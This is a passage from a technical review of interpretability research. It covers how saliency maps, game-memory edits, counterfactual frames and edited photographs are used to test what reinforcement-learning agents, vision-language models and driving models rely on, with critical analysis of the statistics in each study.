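The small size of the correlations is a better argument than their significance. A correlation of 0.274 accounts for about 7.5% of the variation ($0.274^2 \approx 0.075$). The p-values also match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent, although neighbouring steps in a game are not. Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers handled deaths. When an agent died, they kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set the saliency to zero, so an early death changed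 both quantities.

Changing the score changed how the agent played, so these results don't show that the maps were wrong to mark it. But the maps didn't distinguish edits that hurt the agent from edits that did little harm, and they didn't show how the agent used the number. The edits don't fully show this either, because the new number may not fit the rest of the screen, as with an edited score in Breakout. The agent may have looked up the wrong move, or it may have reacted badly to a strange image.

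### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Watching the saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to detect nearby enemies and avoid them. To check whether saliency did vary with distance, they first recorded both for each enemy over 1,000 unedited frames. Then they edited frames to move salient enemies closer to the player or further away.

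| Enemy | Correlation in normal play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

If nearby enemies were more salient, the correlations would be clearly negative. In normal play, the correlation was clearly negative for the fourth enemy and positive but weaker for the third. The second enemy's reported correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint, because its p-value of 0.35 doesn't fit that value over 1,000 frames but would fit one of about −0.030.

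The fourth enemy shows why the edits were necessary. Its saliency rose as it came closer in normal play, but this relation disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. Something else that changes during a game, such as the player's position on the grid, may have affected both distance and saliency.

The edits can't rule out a weak effect. For four of the five enemies, the coefficients and p-values imply only about 100 to 160 measurements each, too few to detect a correlation of 0.1 reliably. The researchers also measured distance as the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. In a maze, an enemy that is close by this measure may have a long way to walk to reach the player, so the agent could respond to danger without responding to this distance.

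### What the case studies establish

All three claims looked plausible on the maps, but none held up when the researchers edited the game. This is good evidence for their conclusion that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. It is weaker evidence about whether the maps were accurate, because if the agent has no general concept of a tunnel, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves.

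In every edited state, the researchers still measured saliency with gradients, blur or object masking, so any distortion from those methods remained. Building a semantic map would require editing the state for each object and comparing the agent's action scores before and after. ToyBox makes such comparisons possible, but the case studies used it to test claims, not to build maps.

The mirror test also assumes that an agent with the right concept will treat a scene and its mirror image alike. That is reasonable for the concept of a tunnel, but an agent that always digs on the same side during training can score highly without learning to handle a tunnel on the other side.

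The evidence comes from one learning algorithm and two deterministic games. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and expect the method to work for other agents that take images as input. They make an exception for repeated edits on agents with memory, because memory of earlier frames can affect an agent's later responses.

### Editing the original games through the console's memory

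ToyBox covers only games that someone has rewritten. The source code of the original Atari games isn't public, but the console's memory stores values such as the position and colour of each object. OCAtari, a set of augmented Atari games, uses these values to supply a list of objects with each frame. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites the values while the game is running.

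In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other edits require more knowledge of the game. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game restores it at the next step, so moving the paddle requires changing cell 21. The console then draws the screen from the altered memory, as it would in normal play.

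One example of an edited game is a version of Pong with a "lazy" opponent. The normal opponent moves up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Saliency maps of Pong agents mark the ball and both paddles, which makes it look as if the agent follows the ball. In the lazy version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle's height no longer matches the ball's.

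An agent trained on normal Pong with PPO, another common learning algorithm, scored 16.0 in the normal game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the agent went from a clear win to a clear loss. Agents trained against the lazy opponent reached 18.1, so the altered game is winnable. Greydanus and colleagues lacked this kind of test when they concluded from blur maps that their Pong agent was exploiting a predictable opponent, although the agents tested here were different from theirs.

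The drop shows that the agent's play depends on how the opponent moves, but the agent may still be using the ball. Suppose an agent moves to the average of the ball's height and the opponent's. If the ball is at 60 and the opponent has stopped at 20, the agent goes to 40 and misses, even though it used the ball's position. Moving the ball in a single frame while leaving the opponent in place would show how much the agent relies on the ball.

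### Recolouring, hiding and moving objects

HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and grew to more than 224 variations of over 33 games a year later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents trained with six learning algorithms on 32 of these variations, from 17 games. All had trained only on the original games. The table gives scores before and after some of the edits for three of the algorithms.

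| Edit | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Seaquest: enemies removed | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
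| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |

In Breakout, the DQN and PPO agents played about as well as before when all the bricks were red, but scored almost nothing when the paddle and ball changed colour. The agents evidently depend on how the paddle and ball look, but not on the bricks' usual colours.

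The PPO agents received their frames in greyscale, so recolouring an object changed only its brightness in their input. A red boxer that a person sees easily may be hard to distinguish in greyscale from a background of similar brightness. The collapse in Boxing could therefore mean that the agent relied on the player's usual shade or that the edit made the player nearly invisible. Testing several shades, some lighter and some darker than the background, would separate these explanations.

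Moving the shields in Space Invaders is a small change, and Blüml and colleagues remark that people often don't notice it, but the DQN agent lost almost 90% of its score. The PPO agent's drop is less certain because the confidence intervals for its two scores overlap.

Removing enemies is harder to interpret because it can also remove the source of the points. Seaquest rewards shooting enemies, so an agent can lose most of its score when they are removed, even if its decisions are no worse. In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. In the earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, people who played this version scored 12,200 on average, up from 2,344, so many points were still available. But PPO agents trained from the start without the enemies also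 scored 0. These scores suggest that the agents never learned the route to the joey, but they are little evidence of how the agents use the image of a monkey.

### Comparing the agents with people

A lower score could also mean that the altered game is harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited more than 120 people online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes, and finally played an altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers measured the change relative to an agent that presses buttons at random:

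$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

Here $M$ and $R$ are the scores of the player and the random agent in the original game, and $M'$ and $R'$ are their scores in the altered one. A player who does no better than random after the edit gets −100%.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the edit added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. The IMPALA agents lost more than half of their score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents did worse.

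The comparison somewhat favours people. The human players all played the altered version last, after the most practice, and could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. This affects the claim about human and machine intelligence in the paper's title more than the results for the agents. An agent whose score falls from 99 to −1 when its own figure changes colour depends on that colour, regardless of how well people play.

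Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents. One agent saw each frame as a black-and-white mask of the objects, so it scored 96 in Boxing with either colour of player. But when the two boxers swapped positions, its score fell to −65, while the pixel-based PPO agent still scored 57. The more abstract input therefore made the agent less sensitive to appearance but no less sensitive to the arrangement of the scene.

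A game score sums up thousands of decisions, so a tester can't use it to find what caused a particular one. That requires editing a single frame and comparing the agent's actions. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) gives examples from Super Mario Bros. In one frame, the agent jumped right while accelerating, but removing either the Goomba, a small walking enemy, or the top of a green pipe made it only jump. In another example, removing a brick changed the action, while removing the ground behind Mario did not. These comparisons nearly form a semantic map, with one result for each object, but someone has to choose which objects to remove.

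### Generating a frame that changes the action

One can also generate a counterfactual state. If the agent chooses action $a$ in frame $s$, a counterfactual state for another action $a'$ is a frame $s'$ that differs as little as possible from $s$ but leads the agent to choose $a'$. In a Space Invaders example from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), the agent moves left and shoots in the original frame but moves right in a generated frame with one enemy missing.

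Their method divides the agent's network into two parts. The first part, $A$, turns the frame into a list of numbers $z = A(s)$, and the second, $\pi$, turns $z$ into a probability for each action. Generating a frame then takes four steps:

1. An encoder $E$ compresses the frame into a description $E(s)$ that should contain everything except what determines the agent's action.
2. The agent's own network computes $z$.
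3. A search moves from $z$ to a nearby point $z^*$ at which $a'$ is more probable.
4. A generator $G$ draws the new frame from the description and the new action probabilities, $s' = G(E(s), \pi(z^*))$.

Olson and colleagues train the encoder and generator to reproduce real frames when they receive the agent's real action probabilities. They minimise the average of

$$\left\| G\big(E(s), \pi(A(s))\big) - s \right\|^2$$

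over many frames of play. On its own, this objective has an easy solution that defeats the purpose. The encoder can store the whole frame in $E(s)$, and the generator can ignore the action probabilities, so changing them would leave the picture as it was. The researchers prevent this with another network, the discriminator, which tries to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$. They train the encoder to make this prediction fail, which forces the generator to get the missing information from $\pi$.

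The search in the third step is difficult because many points near $z$ do not correspond to a realistic frame. Olson and colleagues therefore train an additional network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, to map the agent's numbers to a smoother space, and search there instead.

### Checking generated frames

None of this guarantees that the agent will choose $a'$ when it sees the finished picture. The search finds the action at $z^*$, but the generator only draws a frame that is supposed to match. The direct check is to run the agent on each generated frame and count how often it picks the intended action. For $N$ frames, this gives

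$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(A(s'_i), a) = a'_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the agent chooses the target action $a'_i$ and as 0 if it doesn't. A high value of $V$ is necessary but not sufficient, since a little noise can also change a network's output. The frame must also look like the game and stay close to the original.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a generated Ms. Pac-Man frame that is meant to make the agent move left instead of right, but Ms. Pac-Man doesn't appear in it. Even if the agent chooses "left" there, the frame doesn't help explain the choice it faces in the game.

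A valid and realistic frame can still mislead. The generator learns how frames look when the agent favours a certain action, including objects that tend to be present but don't influence the agent. Suppose an enemy ship nearly always appears with its missile, and the agent reacts only to the missile. The generator is then likely to remove both. The agent's action changes, so the frame counts as valid, and a viewer may conclude that the ship mattered. Conditional filling has a similar weakness, because it attributes importance to features that the model doesn't use. In an Atari game, one can separate the two effects by editing the memory to remove the ship and the missile one at a time.

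### Studies with people

Olson and colleagues ran two studies with non-experts in machine learning. In the first, participants judged whether frames came from the game or from the generator. This tests whether the frames look real to people, but a frame can look real without being a possible state of the game. The researchers also tried an earlier method, the Contrastive Explanations Method, which covered Atari frames with snow-like artefacts.

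The second study tested whether the generated frames helped participants identify a flawed agent. Participants did better with these frames than with either no explanation or similar frames from the real game. The real frames are a demanding comparison because they are certain to show possible game states, but they may differ from the original frame in many ways at once, which makes it hard to see which difference matters.

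In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and Demmler (2023) point out that such research had not gone beyond identifying defective agents. They generate frames by treating the task as translation between sets of images, with one set for each action the agent chooses. They use StarGAN, which learns to redraw an image from one set so that it looks as if it belongs to another. The method needs only the frames and the agent's choices, not access to the agent's network. In their user study, it did best at helping people work out which strategies different agents followed.

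Both studies measured whether people reached correct conclusions about agents, which can catch explanations that are merely attractive. But a frame can help someone recognise a strategy even if some of its changes had no effect on the action, so the checks on the frames themselves are still necessary.

### Later methods

The 2025 survey found only five methods that produce counterfactual states. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of such agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

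In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a user can ask why the agent didn't take a certain action, and a network generates an earlier state of the environment from which the agent would have taken it. Participants who saw these states were significantly better at identifying what in the environment had caused the agent to fail.

*Look Back* (2026) applies a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to Chrome Dino, the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. Given what happened after one action, the model generates the frame that would have followed a different action, keeping the random events the same. This is meant to help agents learn from moves they didn't make. Explaining an agent's decision instead requires changing the frame and observing which action the agent takes.

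## Editing photographs for vision-language models and checking the edits

Researchers can change the scene in a game by overwriting its memory, but to change the scene in a photograph they need a generative model to repaint part of the picture. Most research on such edits tests vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. Many newer agents are built on these models. Questions have an advantage over game moves because each has a correct answer, and a researcher can work out in advance whether an edit should change it. That prediction holds only if the edited picture shows what the researcher asked for.

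### From an instruction to an edited photograph

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edit photographs in four steps to study how vision-language models process objects, attributes and relations:

1. A language model changes one element of a question. "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes "Is the chair made of metal?"
2. The researchers take a box around the chair from the data set's annotations or from an object detector.
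3. A segmentation tool traces the chair's outline inside the box.
4. An inpainting tool repaints the outlined area to match the new question.

Other editors take the whole photograph and a written instruction and return a new picture. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, use a vision-language model to write the instructions. Each instruction must name the object and its location, describe what the object should become while keeping its pose, size and position, and list everything that should stay the same.

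Either kind of editor can make mistakes. Suppose that a photograph shows a red kettle on a stove, the question is what is on the stove, and the instruction is to make the kettle blue. The correct answer should still be "a kettle", but the edit can go wrong in several ways:

- The kettle stays red. A researcher who doesn't check will take the unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignores colour.
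- The wall tiles turn blue too, which makes the edit a fat-hand intervention.
- The whole picture shifts or changes size. The editor that Sun and colleagues used returns a square image, so it has to crop, pad or stretch a photograph of any other shape.
- The blue object now looks like a saucepan. A model that answers "a saucepan" is right, but the researcher will conclude that the colour misled it.

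An edit that is meant to change the answer can also leave two plausible answers. Sun and colleagues tell their instruction writer to reject such edits, along with any that depend on tiny details. Some flaws are harder to prevent, such as the extra fingers that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) mention in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*

### Checking where the picture changed

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, introduce a method called Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT). They ask a model a question, ask it to explain its answer, and then edit something that the explanation cites. If the model says it recognised a stop sign by its octagonal shape, they change the shape. Before they show the model the edited picture, a program checks it:

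1. A language model reads the edit instruction and names the type of edit and the target object.
2. A detector draws a box around the target. It searches the edited image for an added object, and the original image for one that the editor should alter or remove.
3. A segmentation model traces the target inside the box, and the program widens the outline slightly to get a mask $M$.
4. The program matches distinctive points in the two images and warps the edited one to line up with the original, so that a small shift doesn't count as a change everywhere.
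5. It sets $\Delta(p)$ to 1 for each pixel $p$ whose colour, edges or local structure changed by more than a threshold, and to 0 for the others.
6. It computes the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask:

$$r_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \Delta(p), \qquad r_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p \notin M} \Delta(p)$$

Here $|M|$ is the number of pixels in the mask and $|\overline{M}|$ is the number outside it. An edit passes if $r_{\text{in}}$ is above 10% and $r_{\text{out}}$ is below 30%. The researchers retry each failed edit once and discard it if it fails again. About a fifth of the failed edits pass on the retry.

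These limits are loose, especially for small objects. In a million-pixel image where the target covers 5%, an edit can pass with only about 5,000 changed pixels inside the mask and up to 285,000 outside. The check also measures only where the picture changed, so a kettle that turned green instead of blue would pass. The alignment applies only to this comparison, and the model under test receives the unaligned picture, including any shift.

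Ding and colleagues also had two people judge whether 128 edits were valid. The program's verdicts matched one person's in 115 cases and the other's in 122, while the two people agreed with each other in 111. But agreement was easy to reach because most of the edits were good. One person accepted at least 100 edits and the other at least 112, so a program that approved everything would have matched them at least that often. The actual program did better than those minimums, but by less than the raw agreement suggests.

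### Whether stated reasons match behaviour

After the edit, the model answers the question again and gives a new explanation. A language model judges whether the new answer fits the edited picture and whether the new explanation relies only on things still true of that picture. An edit scores 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The model's answer doesn't always have to change after an edit. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights leaves enough evidence for the same answer. But the model fails the test if its explanation still cites the headlights.

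Ding and colleagues tested six models on 300 image-question pairs: 160 about everyday photographs, 80 about driving scenes and 60 about spatial relations. They edited up to two cited features for each pair. The first two columns of the table give results with one feature edited, and the last gives the overall score.

| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
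| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Even the best model failed on about 40% of the edits. Every model's explanations scored lower than its answers, so the models sometimes gave a suitable answer but justified it with something no longer in the picture. All six scored lowest on the spatial questions, from 0.22 to 0.43.

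In one example, a model identified an object as a racket and gave its strings as part of the explanation. The researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, and the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. It may have relied on what rackets usually look like or misread the edited picture. The test can't distinguish between these causes, and only the first would mean the original explanation was false.

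A pass also doesn't establish that the model's first explanation was correct. Suppose a model says it recognised tennis by the racket's strings, but it used the markings on the court. If the researchers remove the strings, the model can still answer "tennis", cite the court instead, and pass, even though its first explanation was wrong. Ding and colleagues accept this limit and say a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency. Testing whether the strings mattered would require edits that leave no other support for the answer.

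The scores also depend on the language model that selects the features to edit and judges the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 or 0.61 with Qwen3-235B in this role and 0.53 or 0.54 with GPT-5.2, depending on the image editor. The gap of about 0.07 between judges is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in the table. Each model's explanations also determine the edits it is tested on, so some models may have faced harder tests than others.

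The two annotators largely agreed with the automatic scores. On 100 edits that both could score, they gave the same verdict 88 times, and the automatic score matched it in 83 of those cases.

### Edits that should change the answer

A stricter design uses only edits that make a different answer correct. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 687 pairs of images, each with one question whose correct answer differs between the two images. The edits change the number, appearance or position of objects, or a visible rule such as the angle of a mirror in a diagram.

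Few of these images are photographs. Software rendered 515 of the pairs from 13 templates, and the other 172 come from MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The rendered pairs are state edits, so they have none of the flaws of a generative editor, but they provide less evidence about how models handle real scenes.

Zhu and colleagues report pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model answers both images correctly, and a second measure called the collapse rate:

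$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer to both images}}{\text{pairs with at least one correct answer}}$$

A high collapse rate means a model often keeps its answer when the answer should change. The table gives both measures in per cent for six of the 24 models. The last column gives pair accuracy when the model received both images in one conversation, with its first answer still visible.

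| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Pair accuracy in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 6.8 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 10.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 | 52.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, kept its answer in half of the relevant pairs, which is more than guessing would produce. With four options, a random guesser has a $7/16$ chance of getting at least one image right and a $2/16$ chance of giving the same answer to both images and being right on one. Its collapse rate is therefore $2/7$, or about 29%. The newer models in the table have rates far below this.

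A low collapse rate doesn't mean a model is good at the task. Kimi K2.6 nearly always changed its answer between the two images, but it got both right in only 41.6% of pairs.

The results from single conversations matter for agents that keep a record of their earlier actions. Qwen3.6-Plus lost more than 30 points when it could see its first answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed and GPT-4o improved. An edit can therefore seem to have less effect on an agent if the tester doesn't clear the agent's memory between runs.

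A model may repeat its answer because it didn't detect the change or because it detected the change but didn't use it. Zhu and colleagues found that collapse was less common when the edits were more conspicuous, which suggests that some failures occur because the model doesn't detect the edit. Collapse remained common in five models trained to use tools for inspecting images more closely. All five were based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their collapse rates were 43% to 53%, compared with 53% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

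### How many edits survive checking

Sun and colleagues built a similar set of pairs by editing existing images. Starting from 5,079 multiple-choice questions, they tried to edit each image so that one of the wrong options became correct. They describe 4,396 of these edits (86.6%) as successful.

"Successful" here means only that the edited image passed a first validation step, which the paper doesn't define in detail, not that the edit made the intended answer correct. A vision-language model then checked each pair, and 2,959 remained (67.3% of the successful edits and 58.3% of the attempts).

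Sun and colleagues say that this second check accepts a pair only if the correct answer changes and the rest of the scene does not. But the prompt they print for it includes the edit instruction and not the question, and covers only how faithfully the new picture follows the instruction. An edit could follow its instruction well and still leave the old answer correct. People would have to inspect a sample to find out how often this happens.

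Wang and colleagues inspected their edits by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit failed or changed something outside the target. This rate isn't comparable to the previous one because the editors, images and standards were different, but both show that researchers can't use an editor's output without checking it.

Edits may also make images easier or harder, which could change a model's accuracy. All six models in the main comparison on Sun and colleagues' pairs did better on the edited images than on the originals. DeepSeek-V4.1, for example, answered 54.4% of the original images correctly and 79.6% of the edited ones. If the edits changed only the relevant evidence, the two images in a pair should be about equally hard on average. Perhaps the editor draws the new feature more clearly than it appeared in the original, or perhaps some of the original answers are wrong.

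Pair accuracy is also a weaker measure of how models respond to an edit than it seems. Kimi-K3 was correct on 70.0% of the originals and 72.9% of the edited images. If success on one image were independent of success on the other, it would get both right in $0.700 \times 0.729$, or 51.1%, of the pairs, and the actual figure was 50.0%. For DeepSeek-V4.1, the expected and actual figures are both about 43%. A low pair accuracy can therefore come from ordinary errors on single images, so a tester needs something like the collapse rate to detect answers that stay the same when they should change.

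### Tracing an edit inside the model

The choice of edit also affects which parts of a network appear to matter. Researchers often study this with activation patching, which requires three runs of a model:

1. Run the model on the original image and store its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted image and record the score of the original answer, $\tilde\ell$.
3. Run it on the corrupted image again, but replace the values of one component with those stored in the first run, and record the new score, $\hat\ell$.

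The component's importance is $\hat\ell - \tilde\ell$. A large value means that restoring this one component recovers much of the original answer's score.

The corrupted image plays the same role as the filling in an attribution map. Let $a(I)$ be a component's value for the original image $I$ and $a(I^*)$ its value for the corrupted image $I^*$. If the two are close, the importance is roughly

$$g \cdot \left(a(I) - a(I^*)\right)$$

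where $g$ is the rate at which the score changes with the component's value. Suppose that the original image shows a puppy on grass and the corrupted one a goat on similar grass. A component that responds only to the grass has nearly the same value in both runs, so its importance is close to zero. If the corrupted image is noise instead, the grass disappears too, and the same component may seem important. An edit therefore highlights components that distinguish a puppy from a goat, while noise can highlight any component that carries information about the picture. Noise also creates an unusual input, with the problems described earlier for patches.

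Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced noise with matched pairs of photographs in a method they call NOTICE. The photographs come from labelled data sets, and the labels in each pair differ in one element, as in "puppy, lying, grass" and "goat, lying, grass". They applied the method to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. BLIP gave the exact answer only 16.1% of the time in the data set with the puppy and the goat, so most of its questions there were excluded.

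They compared corruptions by measuring the importance of each layer's attention and MLP blocks as whole units. Attention moves information between tokens, such as from part of an image to a word, while MLP blocks process each token separately. With matched photographs, the MLP blocks in early and middle layers were important. With noise, only the last MLP layer stood out. The questions and the patching procedure were the same, so the corruption must have caused the difference.

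Showing that the matched photographs give the better result is harder. Golovanevsky and colleagues favour that result partly because earlier research on language models also found middle layers important, but matching an expected pattern doesn't prove it correct. Two photographs with matching labels may also differ in background, lighting and pose. The researchers argue that this matters little because image encoders recognise objects in many settings, but a component inside the network could still respond to the background. More convincingly, they got very similar patterns on BLIP when they made the second image by inpainting the first.

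### Which attention heads the two studies identify

Each attention layer contains several heads, which can pick up different information. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for heads with unusually large effects across three tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that help or hinder correct answers about attributes, objects and relations. In the table, L3.H0 means head 0 in layer 3.

| Study | Model | Heads | Reported role |
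|---|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | BLIP | L3.H0 | Links a word to the matching part of the image |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | BLIP | L5.H3 | Usually directs attention away from the named object |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | BLIP | L0.H11 | Reduces attention to uninformative areas |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | LLaVA | L16.H24, L18.H10, L18.H30, L19.H15, L21.H30, L31.H27 | Reduce attention to uninformative areas |
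| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | L15.H7, L16.H1, L22.H11 | Help with attributes |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | L0.H11, L11.H7, L26.H11 | Help with objects |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | L13.H8, L14.H15 | Help with relations |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA | L29.H11, L30.H11, L31.H11 | Hinder all three |
| Wang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | L6.H30, L11.H27 | Help with attributes |
| Wang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | L7.H20, L11.H28, L12.H31, L23.H30 | Help with objects |
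| Wang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | L15.H22, L23.H16, L31.H19 and four others | Help with relations |
| Wang and colleagues | InstructBLIP | L30.H30 | Hinders all three |

The LLaVA heads from the first study in this table are those that mattered both when the researchers changed the image and when they changed the words of the question. Golovanevsky and colleagues list a seventh such head, but they label it L28.H2 in their text and L28.H7 in their table. They also list 12 heads that mattered only for changes to the image and two that mattered only for changes to the words.

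Neither study shows whether noise identifies different heads than edited photographs do. Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with matched photographs only for whole layers and blocks. Wang and colleagues used edited photographs to study layers, and found that LLaVA and InstructBLIP connect words with objects earlier than with attributes and relations. But they ranked heads on unedited photographs, by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changed. The ranking therefore did not depend on the corruption they used for the layers.

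The two studies also disagree on which heads matter in LLaVA. Golovanevsky and colleagues name 21 of its 1,024 heads, and the full lists from Wang and colleagues contain about 80, but no head appears in both. Two random selections of these sizes would share one or two heads on average. The difference in images may not be the only cause, because the studies also used different questions and measured importance differently.

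The position of the patch also matters. Golovanevsky and colleagues found their LLaVA heads by patching at the marker that opens the model's turn, where some heads changed the score by as much as 0.4 on average. When they patched at the word for the correct answer instead, the largest average effect was 0.016 and no head met their criterion.

There is some independent evidence that the heads Wang and colleagues identified affect LLaVA's answers. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones raised it to 89.5%. On POPE, a separate set of questions about which objects are present, the same adjustment raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

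### Image similarity as evidence for an edit

To support their edits over noise and masks, Wang and colleagues measured how similar each altered image was to its original. They ran both through LLaVA's image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Identical images score 1. The table gives average scores for three kinds of question.

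| Change to the image | Colour | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic edit | 0.917 | 0.897 | 0.854 |
| Gaussian noise, intensity 10 | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.792 |
| Gaussian noise, intensity 80 | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.488 |
| Masking | 0.601 | 0.682 | 0.421 |
| Redrawing the whole image | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their edits change the meaning of a picture and disturb little else, but the scores support only the second part. An editor that changes nothing gets a perfect score, and a small edit to the wrong object also scores high. If an editor changes both a shirt and the tie on it, the score may hardly fall, even though the researcher can no longer tell which change affected the answer. A correct edit to something large, such as the sky, may score lower than any of these.

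The light noise scores nearly as high as the edits in all three columns, even though it doesn't isolate colour, objects or actions. A high score therefore can't be evidence that an edit isolates any of them.

A low score doesn't show that an image is off-distribution either, because the measure compares the image with one particular photograph, not with the training images. The encoder would represent an ordinary photograph of another scene very differently from the original, but that photograph might be just like the images the model was trained on.

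Manual inspection and a further selection step give Wang and colleagues better evidence. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly on the original photograph and changed its answer after the edit, so the edits they studied did affect the output. But this also removed every case where the model ignored the edit, and an accidental change elsewhere in the picture could have caused some of the changed answers.

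A more direct check is to ask about parts of the picture that should be the same. If a model changes its answer about the chair's material but not about the table or the number of people, the edit probably affected only the chair. Sun and colleagues include a control like this, asking questions unrelated to the edited region. The best of the three large models they tested, Qwen3.8-27B, answered correctly on both images in 69.9% of these pairs. The remaining failures include questions it got wrong both times, so this figure doesn't measure how often an edit changed an unrelated answer. Counting only the answers that changed would measure this better, and a person could then check whether the edits in those pictures had altered anything outside their target.

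## Removing and altering objects in driving models' camera images

A driving model's decision to stop or go, or its planned path, may depend on several cameras, earlier frames and a record of the car's own motion. An edit to one image has to be consistent with all of these, a difficulty that doesn't arise when editing a single photograph.

### Finding the road user behind a stop

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) trained a model that takes three video frames, covering about a second, and outputs scores for "Go" and "Stop". When the output was "Stop", they removed one vehicle or pedestrian at a time from all three frames and ran the model again. They treated the object whose removal gave the highest "Go" score as the cause of the stop.

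To remove an object, the researchers masked its area in the image and used partial convolutions, which are network layers that compute their output from the unmasked pixels. They also deleted the object from a separate list of road users that the model receives.

The results were compared with human labels of what had made the original driver stop or swerve. Average accuracy was 81.0% for congestion, 43.0% for crossing vehicles, 39.8% for parked vehicles and 27.0% for crossing pedestrians. Picking an object at random had an accuracy of between 5.5% and 15.1%. These figures measure agreement with what the driver reacted to, which may differ from what the model responded to.

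Redundant causes are a problem here too. Li and colleagues point out that removing the car in front may change nothing if the traffic light is red. By contrast, masking any one pedestrian in a group produced a high "Go" score, although the others were still in the road. Scores were lower when the researchers used inpainting instead. They suspect that the masks also weakened the model's response to the people next to the gap.

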